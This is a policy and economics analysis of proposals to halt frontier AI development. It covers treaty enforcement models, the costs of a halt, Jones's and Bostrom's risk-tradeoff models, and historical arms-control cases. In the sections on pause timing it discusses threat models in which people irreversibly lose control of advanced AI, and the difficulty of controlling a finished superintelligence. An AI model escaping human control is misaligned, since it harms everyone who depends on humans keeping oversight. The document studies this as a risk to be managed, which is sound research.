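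The threat to restart is also less credible if racing is very dangerous. Gan ran the model with the risks in an AI Futures Project scenario, where a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe about 80% of the time. At first, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join such a race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Cooperation was possible in the model only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after some safety research had made a race less deadly. People who think a race would probably kill everyone therefore need another way to deter cheating. Scher and colleagues rely on sanctions, sabotage and force, which Gan's model leaves out.

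Plan A's pause would last 60 months, far beyond the date in Gan's main example. One remedy is to slow the growth of computing power. The draft treaty would let the council limit how many AI chips are made each year and would restrict research on better ones. If total computing power stopped growing, the response window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. Participants in the discussion of Plan A noted that the plan relies on building more data centres while holding back better algorithms. If that construction continued during the pause, it would shorten the time to respond. Gan also finds that the agreement could last until month 25.5 if both countries committed to the same safety research, because this would make cooperation more valuable.

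### Whether the rivals would agree

Friedman doubts that better technology could make an agreement last, because inspections cannot give either government a reason to stay in as its leaders and relative power change. Both would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and each would worry that the other was using inspections to spy. Scher and colleagues answer that governments could begin with transparency and other easy steps, and would accept the rest once they understood the danger. The easy steps are plausible even between rivals, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limited measures before larger ones. The later steps require both governments to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, which they cannot learn from inspections.

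Scher and colleagues openly accept that the United States would lose its lead. They estimate that if it stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the halt has to apply everywhere. Gan points out that a joint halt would preserve the present gap between the two countries. That would disadvantage the United States if it expected to widen its lead, but favour it if China was about to catch up. The reverse would be true for China. As with the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, the country that was behind would have more to gain by cheating.

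### Surveillance and the abuse of power

A government could misuse many of the tools for enforcing a halt. The draft would let officials monitor the employment of AI researchers and put auditors in their workplaces. Scher's later list includes monitoring software on work computers, sting operations and lie detectors, and Scher warns that governments could use such tools for political repression. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would threaten freedom more, because it might give unrivalled power to one to ten people at the company that built it. That is a good argument if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it, but it does not show that the powers created by a treaty would be safe. Scher and colleagues propose limiting those powers by law and making their use more transparent.

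The hardware rules would affect few people directly. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that Plan A mainly regulates specialised chips such as the H100, which the post prices at $40,000, rather than phones or laptops. Hundreds of small chips linked together are a poor substitute because they exchange data slowly and have too little memory.

Limits on research are harder to reconcile with a free society, since they restrict what people may publish and teach. American law already treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, works them out, but whether the Constitution allows this is unsettled. In 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. An AI treaty would apply similar secrecy to a much larger field with many commercial uses. Without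 the research limits, however, the computing power needed for a dangerous model would keep falling, and governments might eventually have to monitor the ordinary computers that the treaty now exempts.

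## What a halt to frontier AI would cost

Governments could stop companies from training more capable AI models while letting people use existing ones. They could also order companies to switch off existing models, which would take away services that millions of people use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the open letters of 2023 and 2025 would all leave existing models running.

In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated from survey answers that the average American user would want $98 to go without generative AI for a month. Across 82 million adult users, that comes to about $97 billion a year, which gives some idea of what switching off existing tools would cost. People may misjudge how much they would miss a service, but the loss would probably be larger today because the tools have improved and spread. A halt only to new training would avoid this loss, since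 people could keep using existing tools.

### The money at stake in 2026

The largest sums are in construction. Tom's Hardware published a tally of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, much of it in data centres. The tally was made after first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their planned investment. Axios reported OpenAI's revenue in September and Reuters reported Anthropic's in August, both citing unnamed sources. Nvidia published its sales, and Bloomberg reported the price at which OpenAI hoped to sell new shares.

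| Item | Figure | Status | Effect of a halt that permits existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment by the four companies in 2026 | About $725 billion | Company plans | Partly lost |
| OpenAI's revenue, annual rate | Near $70 billion | Unaudited, unconfirmed | Mostly kept at first |
| Anthropic's revenue, annual rate | Over $65 billion | Unaudited, unconfirmed | Mostly kept at first |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales in one quarter | $89 billion | Published, unaudited | Probably a large fall |
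| OpenAI's proposed valuation | About $1.4 trillion | Report of negotiations | Probably a large fall |

An annual rate scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year, so it overstates what a fast-growing company has earned. Most of this revenue would continue at first because customers are paying for existing models. Developers would also save money. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, only about $2 billion of it on answering users' requests. But in time, other companies would catch up with the frozen frontier, and competition would push prices down.

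Investors would lose more than customers, because they expected better models when they paid for shares and data centres. The buildings and chips would keep some value, since they could still run existing models. Companies do not say how much of their new capacity is for training, so the share of the investment at risk is uncertain.

The losses would spread well beyond the AI companies. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a fall in share prices as severe as the dotcom crash would wipe out over $20 trillion of American households' wealth and more than $15 trillion held by foreign investors. A sudden halt could set off such a fall, although disappointing profits could too.

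Adding lost share value to the lost benefits of future AI would count some of those benefits twice, because share prices already include investors' guesses about them. A crash would do further harm if it made banks fail or households cut their spending. Phasing in a halt over several years would soften the shock but give developers time to rush their work before the deadline.

### Productivity gains so far

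AI has raised output in some jobs. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them solve about 15% more problems an hour, with beginners gaining most. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads.

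The gains are harder to see in company accounts and pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records for 2023 and 2024. AI users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours. In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey reported that 37% of the companies it surveyed saw an effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier.

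A halt to new training would preserve these gains, and firms would probably keep finding better uses for existing models. The cost depends on what future models would have added. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Other economists think that AI able to do research by itself could make the economy grow by 10% a year or more.

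### How long to accept the risk for faster growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) starts from the optimistic end of this range. In his model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g*, but each year of using it carries a probability *d* of killing everyone. Society has to decide when to stop using it.

One more year of AI raises consumption permanently by *g*. It also puts everyone's future at risk with probability *d*. If people value a year of life at *v* times their yearly consumption, the expected loss is *d* × *v*. Society should therefore continue while *d* × *v* is less than *g*, and stop when:

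*v* = *g* / *d*

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, which makes *v* about 6. As people get richer, *v* rises because each extra dollar matters less to them and they have a better life to lose. How fast it rises depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, whereas with a relative risk aversion of 2, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

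Suppose that *g* is 10% and *d* is 1%, so society stops when *v* reaches 10. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, the results are:

- With logarithmic utility, *v* = 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when *c* is about 55, which takes 40 years. The cumulative risk of extinction is 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or 33%.
- With a relative risk aversion of 2, *v* = 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when *c* is about 1.57, which takes 4.5 years. The cumulative risk is about 4%.

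These figures match Jones's own. The same technology therefore justifies accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction under one common assumption about well-being and a 4% chance under another. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*d* is 5, which is below 6, and society should stop at once under both assumptions. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", so the model cannot show whether a halt is justified today.

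The model also assumes that consumption never grows again after society gives up AI, although American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years without it. This assumption makes a halt look more expensive than it would be.

### The value of longer lives

A second model in the same paper allows for that ordinary growth. Society either refuses the AI or accepts it along with a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10%, and the death rate may also halve. For a relative risk aversion of 2 and Jones's discount rate of 1%, the value of the future in the model's units is:

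7 / (0.01 + death rate) − 1 / (0.01 + death rate + growth rate)

| Future | Growth | Death rate | Value | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2% | 1% | 325 | – |
| AI brings growth only | 10% | 1% | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI brings growth and longer lives | 10% | 0.5% | 458 | 29% |

The highest acceptable risk is the one at which the two choices are equally good. In the last row, a 29% chance of losing everything reduces 458 to about 325.

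In this model, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit. The benefit of extra years of life has no such limit, so halving the death rate matters far more than raising consumption. In another version, where AI brings infinite consumption and society discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk with longer lives rises to about 91%, partly because the population grows faster when people live longer and the birth rate stays the same.

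The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mostly on the assumption about longer lives. If ordinary medicine alone halved the death rate, the value of refusing the AI would rise from 325 to 438, and the acceptable risk would fall back to about 4.3%.

Jones mentions two other considerations that could favour waiting. Safety research might lower the risk in the meantime. Also, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse in the model than the certain death of a tenth of the population, but many people think it is worse.

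### How much risk reduction is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The main example has a 1% chance of extinction within about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in this example is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

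The answer is so large because, if a statistical life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP. The comparison is loose because nobody showed that the pandemic response was worth its cost.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and how well spending works. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33%, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. None of these results counts future generations.

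The same values give a rough test for a ten-year halt. After discounting, removing a 1% risk entirely is worth about 1.2 years of GDP, or 12% of GDP a year for ten years. If new models would have added half a percentage point to yearly growth, a halt would be worthwhile, because it would cost about 5% of GDP in the tenth year and less than 3% on average. If the models would have raised growth from 2% to 10%, the yearly loss would pass 12% in the second year, and the halt would be too expensive at that level of risk. A halt that only postponed the danger would be worth much less than one that gave researchers time to reduce it.

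### Deaths during a delay

Despite his earlier work on existential risk, Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that long delays to superintelligence could be a mistake for people alive today. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, each year of delay would mean it arrived too late for about 62 million people.

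People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. Bostrom supposes that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Even if launching superintelligence immediately had a 97% chance of killing everyone, people's expected remaining life would be 3% × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years without it.

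That calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. Most proposals for a halt would allow superintelligence eventually, so Bostrom's models of when to launch are more relevant. In these models, safety research gradually lowers the risk while people continue to die of other causes. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year but would have survived if a launch had succeeded.

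Suppose launching the AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each year of waiting cuts that risk by a tenth. The first year of waiting lowers it by 2 percentage points. But Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year, so waiting a year also means a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that had an 80% chance of going well, a loss of 2 points. Each later year lowers the risk by less, so the best policy in this example is to launch within a year.

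A death rate of one in 40 gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. About 62 million people die each year, which is only about 0.75% of the world's population, partly because so many people are young. At the 0.75% rate, the first year of waiting loses about 0.6 points and gains 2, and the best delay is roughly ten years, when the risk has fallen to about 7%. The case for a very short delay in this example therefore depends on an unrealistic death rate.

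Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Very fast research favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small. Very slow research does too, because waiting achieves little, except when the risk is so extreme that the model recommends never launching. Several other assumptions change the timing:

- Discounting future years of life usually lengthens the wait, because the centuries that people might gain count for less.
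- A much better quality of life after success shortens it.
- Risk aversion lengthens it, since people may not want to stake the 40 years they expect on a chance of 1,400.
- Giving priority to the worst off shortens it, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

A more detailed model separates the time before superintelligence is ready from a pause between that point and its full release. Bostrom assumes that safety research would advance fastest in the first weeks and months after researchers could study the finished system, remain fairly quick for about another year, and then slow down. In many cases the best policy is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

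Safety tests can improve on a fixed delay. In another version, developers do not know how dangerous the system is and test it each time they have cut its risk by a further 20%. They release it sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

A late pause would require developers to keep control of a finished superintelligence while they studied it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this safely, so they want to stop much earlier. Bostrom's recommended order therefore makes sense only if releasing the system is more dangerous than creating or testing it.

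Bostrom's paper covers only people now alive and leaves out unusual considerations such as the moral status of digital minds. He also says that no policy follows from the calculations alone, since nobody controls the date of superintelligence and a badly designed pause could do harm.

### Future generations, consent and medical AI

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that these limits leave out too much. He cares about future generations, but the model gives them no weight, even though an early launch would put their existence at risk. Bostrom acknowledges that counting them can justify very long delays. In a 2003 paper he calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

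Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He expects most would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. That is a guess, and people who are dying might answer differently, but Bostrom has no survey showing that they would accept the much higher risks in the paper.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, because a patient normally decides whether to have the operation. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. A halt would impose risks on people too, including some whom a faster cure might have saved. But those people would face existing diseases, whereas launching superintelligence would expose everyone to a new danger that a few companies had chosen.

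The benefits are also uncertain. If successful superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never comparison would fall from 97% to 33%. If it had a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the limit would be about 77%. The launch-or-never result can therefore hold despite considerable doubt about whether superintelligence would extend lives, but it does little to show whether a delay of five or ten years would be worthwhile.

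Some of the medical benefit could arrive during a halt. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train. The draft treaty would not require approval for a training run of that size. ESM3, a larger model for designing proteins, took 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just above the threshold for the treaty's ban, so it would have needed an exemption.

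Better medicine would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom considers a breakthrough that would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Launching superintelligence 50 years from now might then be best, because most people alive today could still expect to benefit and researchers would have decades to make it safe. Nobody knows whether specialised AI could produce such a breakthrough. A halt that obstructed medical research would do much more harm than one that allowed it, and the number of lives lost would depend on which cures only the most advanced systems could find.

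### Faster progress after a pause

Bostrom lists a "compute overhang" among the ways a pause could backfire. This is a stock of unused computing power that allows sudden progress when the pause ends. If computing power doubled every six months, a company that resumed after three years would have 64 times as much as when it stopped. The world would also have had no chance to adapt to intermediate models. The stock would probably grow more slowly than this, because companies would have less reason to buy chips during a pause.

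Whether a pause raises the total risk depends on when it begins. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of running a powerful model, which accumulates for as long as the model runs, from the danger of each increase in capability. In its example, taken from the AI Futures Project, AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control.

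In the least favourable case, where safety research achieves nothing, an early 12-month pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.9 percentage points, but one that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7. The early pause helps because computing power grows while people run a relatively safe model. Developers then pass through the most dangerous levels more quickly and spend less time running those models. The late pause increases the risk because people spend an extra year with a model that is already dangerous, when little development remains to speed up. A pause that starts around month 13 has no net effect on the risk.

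Slowing development without stopping it can also raise the risk if safety research does not work. In the example, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power instead of 50% raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because developers spend longer at each capability level.

These results rest on two strong assumptions: that computing power keeps growing whatever the regulator does, and that the danger of an increase in capability depends on its size, not its speed. If sudden increases are much more dangerous than gradual ones, the rapid progress after an early pause could raise the risk. If the halt also stopped the growth of computing power, developers would not speed up afterwards, and a pause in which safety research achieved nothing would only prolong the time spent with the current model. The probabilities are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements.

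Productive safety research changes the result much more than the overhang does. In Gan's main example, each month of safety research at the usual rate removes about 8% of the danger from later models. Under that assumption, a 12-month pause at the beginning that moves computing power from capability research to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Even this kind of pause would raise the risk if it started after about month 17, because the model would already be dangerous to run and there would be little development left for the research to make safer.

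Customers could lose a lot from such a pause if developers also took computing power away from existing services. Gan looks for the cheapest plan of this kind that keeps the monthly danger below a fixed limit and delays progress by no more than a year. In that plan, developers put all their computing power into safety research for 7.5 months, and customers receive no service during that time. This gives up 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years, but about half of their value over the first two. Keeping existing models running would avoid the interruption but leave less computing power for the research that makes the pause worthwhile.

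## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main attempts at restraint since 1958. The decisive actors are those whose refusal would have defeated the attempt's purpose. "So far" means up to late 2026.

| What stopped | Benefit forgone | Substitute | What outsiders can observe | Decisive actors | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | A deterrent it no longer needed | Better foreign relations | Plant records, equipment | 1 | 37 years so far |
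| Deployment above New START's limits | A larger ready force | Warheads in storage | Missiles, bombers, covered warheads | 2 | 15 years |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | New designs, safety fixes | Very little | Large explosions, not preparations | 3 | Under 3 years |
| Tests in the air, under water and in space | Simpler testing | Underground tests | Fallout, sound | 3, later 5 | 63 years so far; France and China stayed out at first |
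| All nuclear tests | Proof of new designs | Simulation | Explosions of 500 tonnes or more | 5 | 30 years so far among the five largest powers |
| Biological weapons | An unreliable weapon | Nuclear weapons, for some | Very little | 2, later many | 51 years so far; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Chemical weapons | Ageing stocks | Other weapons | Stocks, factories | 2 with most of the stocks | 29 years so far, with violations |
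| Weather modification in war | Probably slight | Other weapons | Very little | 2 | 48 years so far |
| Some recombinant-DNA experiments | Months of research | Other experiments | Published work | A few leading laboratories | 7 months, as intended |
| US-funded gain-of-function studies | Up to 21 studies | Other virology | Grant reports | 1 funder | 3 years |
| CFCs | Cheap, safe coolants | Other coolants | Gas in the air | A few producers, later all countries | 30 years so far in rich countries |
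| New Zealand's offshore exploration | Future oil and gas | Existing fields, imports | Permits, rigs | 1 government | 7 years |
| Some AI training at two companies | Weeks of progress | Existing models | Very little | 1 company each | 11 days to several weeks |

How easily outsiders can spot a violation does not predict how long an agreement lasts. Anyone could check compliance with New Zealand's ban, yet it lasted only seven years, while the Biological Weapons Convention has survived for half a century without inspectors. Having few decisive actors does not guarantee that an agreement will last either. Three governments failed to keep the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, while nearly every country gave up CFCs.

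The availability of substitutes fits the record better. Most of the restraints that lasted for decades left people another way to get much of what they wanted, such as testing underground or using a different coolant. The 1958 moratorium offered very little in place of new warhead designs. But several of the short pauses ended when their organisers intended, and with thirteen cases that differ in so many ways, it is easier to rule out a simple explanation than to prove one.

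### Inspection and military secrets

Rivals could save money by limiting weapons together, but they rarely do, and military spending took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors look everywhere. It argues that states refuse because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how weak the country is or how to attack it.

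Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps the agreement if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitors catch it if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, *G* is the gain from having the new weapon instead of being caught, and *k* is the cost of the programme. The state also loses its reward if the programme succeeds, because it has to reveal the weapon to benefit from it.

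If *λ* is 10%, *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1, monitors need at least a 17% chance of catching the programme. They need a 44% chance if the programme is twice as likely to succeed, and 50% if the weapon is instead worth twice as much. This is why a limit of zero warheads requires closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred.

Inspection also has an upper limit. With enough access, the monitoring state could gain more by using what it learned to attack or rearm than by keeping the agreement. If raising the chance of detection above 40% required that much access, only the first of these three agreements would be possible.

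Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war fits the theory well. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and sites belonging to the security service that guarded him. That service also had the job of hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to question its staff. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

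Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in yards that spies could watch. They did not limit aircraft or armies. Those limits would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British promise of protection.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them at its own plants. The 1987 treaty instead relied on narrower inspections, which included using a sensor at a missile factory to identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

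Other writers emphasise politics. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, starts with why adversaries negotiate at all, a question that precedes enforcement. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible between the United States, which wants to preserve the existing order, and rivals that want to change it. This claim is too strong, because the United States and the Soviet Union had opposed aims in 1987 and still destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

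The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) blames weak enforcement, claiming that the US government avoids acting on violations in order to protect the negotiating process. The slow Western response to the Soviet biological programme partly fits this claim, though the evidence was also poor for years. None of these theories explains New Zealand's ban, which involved no foreign rival and no military secrets.

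### Telling military use from civilian use

In 2023 Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed that agreements to limit a technology are least likely when its military uses are hard for outsiders to tell from its civilian ones and it is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

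Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies. In cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since about 1970, they found that military uses were hard to tell from civilian ones and that the technology was spread widely through the armed forces and the economy. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. An enrichment plant can also supply either reactors or bombs, but countries have been more willing to let inspectors into these plants because they are few and separate from most other military work.

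The next table applies both theories to the technologies the proposed halts would cover. The ratings for AI are a judgement, since neither theory was tested on it.

| Technology | Military and civilian uses | Spread | Secrets that inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Easy to tell apart | Few sites | The weapon's design |
| Uranium and plutonium | Hard to tell apart | Few sites | Mostly nuclear ones |
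| AI chips | Hard to tell apart | Wide and growing | AI models, customers' data, military work |
| AI research | Hard to tell apart | Wide | The new methods themselves |
| Pathogens | Hard to tell apart | Wide | Drug firms' methods, defence research |

Warheads do not fit Vaynman and Volpe's argument well. They have no civilian use and few owners, so by that argument they should be easy to limit, yet no treaty between nuclear powers has required inspectors to confirm that a warhead is genuine. Coe and Vaynman's argument fits better, because the object inspectors need to examine is secret.

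The Biological Weapons Convention is also an awkward case for Vaynman and Volpe's theory, because it limits a technology with both problems. They count it in their favour because it has no effective verification. This makes their theory difficult to refute, since both missing treaties and weak ones count as support.

The two theories also differ on why the superpowers agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after an attempt to freeze them failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the move of missiles into silos, which made their launch sites look different from those for space rockets. Both changes happened over the same years, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

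One way to avoid the problem of dual use is to ban an activity whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman note that governments between the world wars could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have been easier to check but might have done too much economic damage. The draft AI treaty of 2025 would similarly limit large training runs for everyone. Inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for a hospital or an army, but they would still enter buildings that hold military and commercial secrets.

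A ban on mirror organisms would also apply regardless of their purpose, and at present it would cost far less. AI research is the hardest to limit, because a small team needs little equipment and an inspector who understood the team's method could copy it.

### Whether governments only give up weak technologies

One sceptical explanation for much of the record is that governments give up only what they do not want. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) thinks the biological and chemical bans were easier to agree because some powerful countries considered these weapons less effective than others they had. He also thinks that only the chemical treaty includes monitoring because chemical weapons seemed more useful on the battlefield than biological ones. By contrast, after eight years of talks on autonomous weapons, governments barely managed in 2021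 to agree on ten more days of discussion.

The convention on weather modification is a useful test of this objection. From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over enemy supply routes in South-East Asia to lengthen the monsoon. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 1976. It prohibits hostile changes to the environment that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects on another member, but allows peaceful weather modification and has no inspectors. Cremer and Kemp credit it with curbing further research.

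The technology's weakness probably explains more. Cloud seeding can at best draw some extra rain from suitable clouds, and American officials could not verify how well the wartime flights had worked. The United States had also renounced hostile climate modification in 1972, before there was a treaty.

The convention permits civilian research, which helps separate the two explanations. In 2003 the US National Research Council reported that federal spending on weather-modification research had fallen from about $20 million a year in the late 1970s to less than $500,000. That fall can be due to disappointing results but not to a ban on military use. The convention could still become important if someone learns to control the weather reliably.

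The AI researcher Katja Grace has collected examples that weaken the sceptic's case. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year. Her other examples include nuclear power, human cloning and genetic changes to human embryos. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

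The vaccine shows that governments can forgo something of great value, though perhaps wrongly in this case. But none of these technologies offered a country a quick and decisive lead over its rivals. Genetic enhancement, for instance, would take decades to bring benefits even if it worked. National regulators and public opinion restrained most of these technologies, so nobody had to persuade an enemy to stop too.

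Intermediate-range missiles are a stronger counterexample, because they were modern, expensive weapons that both superpowers had recently deployed. Yet each side kept long-range missiles, bombers and submarines that could reach many of the same targets. The sceptic's claim is therefore more convincing if it is about how much a state loses overall, rather than just how valuable the technology is. If so, a halt to frontier AI would be exceptionally difficult if those leading its development expected an advantage that no other technology could match.

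Some halts also strengthen the countries that accept them. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments use arms control to seek advantage as well as disarmament and stability, often several at once. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, describes Cold War arms control as partly a way for the two superpowers to contain challenges to their dominance. A halt that freezes one country's lead may therefore appeal to that country, but it gives the others a reason to object.

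### Surveillance and emergency powers

A halt that covers only large factories need not affect most people's privacy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered the harder case of a technology that would let a few people with ordinary equipment cause mass destruction. Among billions of people, someone would probably do it, and punishment would come too late. Preventing this might require watching everyone all the time, perhaps before anyone had invented the technology.

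He described a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would search the recordings for signs of forbidden work, and officers would decide whether to send police or drones. He suggested it might cost $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 1% of the world's output.

The danger of abuse is a bigger problem than the money. Cremer and Kemp warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use an emergency to take powers they later keep. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions are still broadly the basis of American surveillance. One study of natural disasters found that more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. This does not prove the powers caused the deaths, because badly governed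 countries may also give their leaders more power.

Cremer and Kemp also find little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They point out that the armed forces, powerful states and large technology firms that control surveillance are often also the main builders of dangerous technologies. A system they run might catch an amateur but overlook a secret government laboratory.

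Defenders of halts can reply that unchecked development also concentrates power, as Scher and colleagues argue about the makers of superintelligence. Cremer and Kemp's own example of nuclear weapons supports this reply. The weapons gave the US president sole authority to order an attack that could kill tens of millions, and officials used the danger of nuclear war to justify new secrecy. Both powers resulted from governments' failure to stop the technology, rather than from a ban.

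How much surveillance a halt needs depends largely on how small a dangerous violation can be. The restraints in the first table relied on seismometers, air samples, factory visits, grant rules or trust, and none required governments to watch the whole population. Bans on small AI experiments or home-made pathogens would need much more intrusive monitoring, so protecting privacy is another reason to act while a technology still requires large or unusual equipment.

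### How one halt affects another

A halt can remove a defence against a different danger. Ending biotechnology would leave people with fewer vaccines against a natural pandemic, and a broad halt to AI could slow the design of new medicines. The United States found it easier to renounce biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, so a country that gave up its nuclear arsenal might become more interested in biological weapons as a deterrent.

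Phasing out fossil fuels could make nuclear disarmament harder if many countries built reactors and their own enrichment plants. The CIA warned in a 1957 report that a country with a substantial civil nuclear programme would need relatively little extra investment to start making weapons. Solar and wind power avoid that problem, and countries with reactors could also buy fuel from abroad instead of enriching their own.

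Failure in one area can also make another danger worse. If emissions fall too slowly, governments may try to cool the planet by releasing reflective particles into the stratosphere. Cremer and Kemp note that if a nuclear war then stopped the releases for a long time, temperatures would rise rapidly. But some halts help with more than one problem. Ending CFC production protected the ozone layer and slowed global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases.

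Halts compete for the attention of a few governments, above all the United States, China and Russia, and even more for the concessions their leaders are willing to make. To win China's consent to AI inspections, for example, an American president might have to drop demands for limits on China's nuclear arsenal. Talks on biological weapons were due in December 2026, a few weeks after the climate conference in Antalya, but the meetings themselves compete little because different officials handle these subjects.

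A conflict over one issue, or the misuse of inspections, can damage agreements on others. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 led President Jimmy Carter to ask the Senate to postpone its vote on a new missile treaty, which it never approved. Russia suspended New START during the war in Ukraine. Governments that remember the CIA's infiltration of weapons inspection teams in Iraq may be less willing to admit foreign inspectors to AI data centres.

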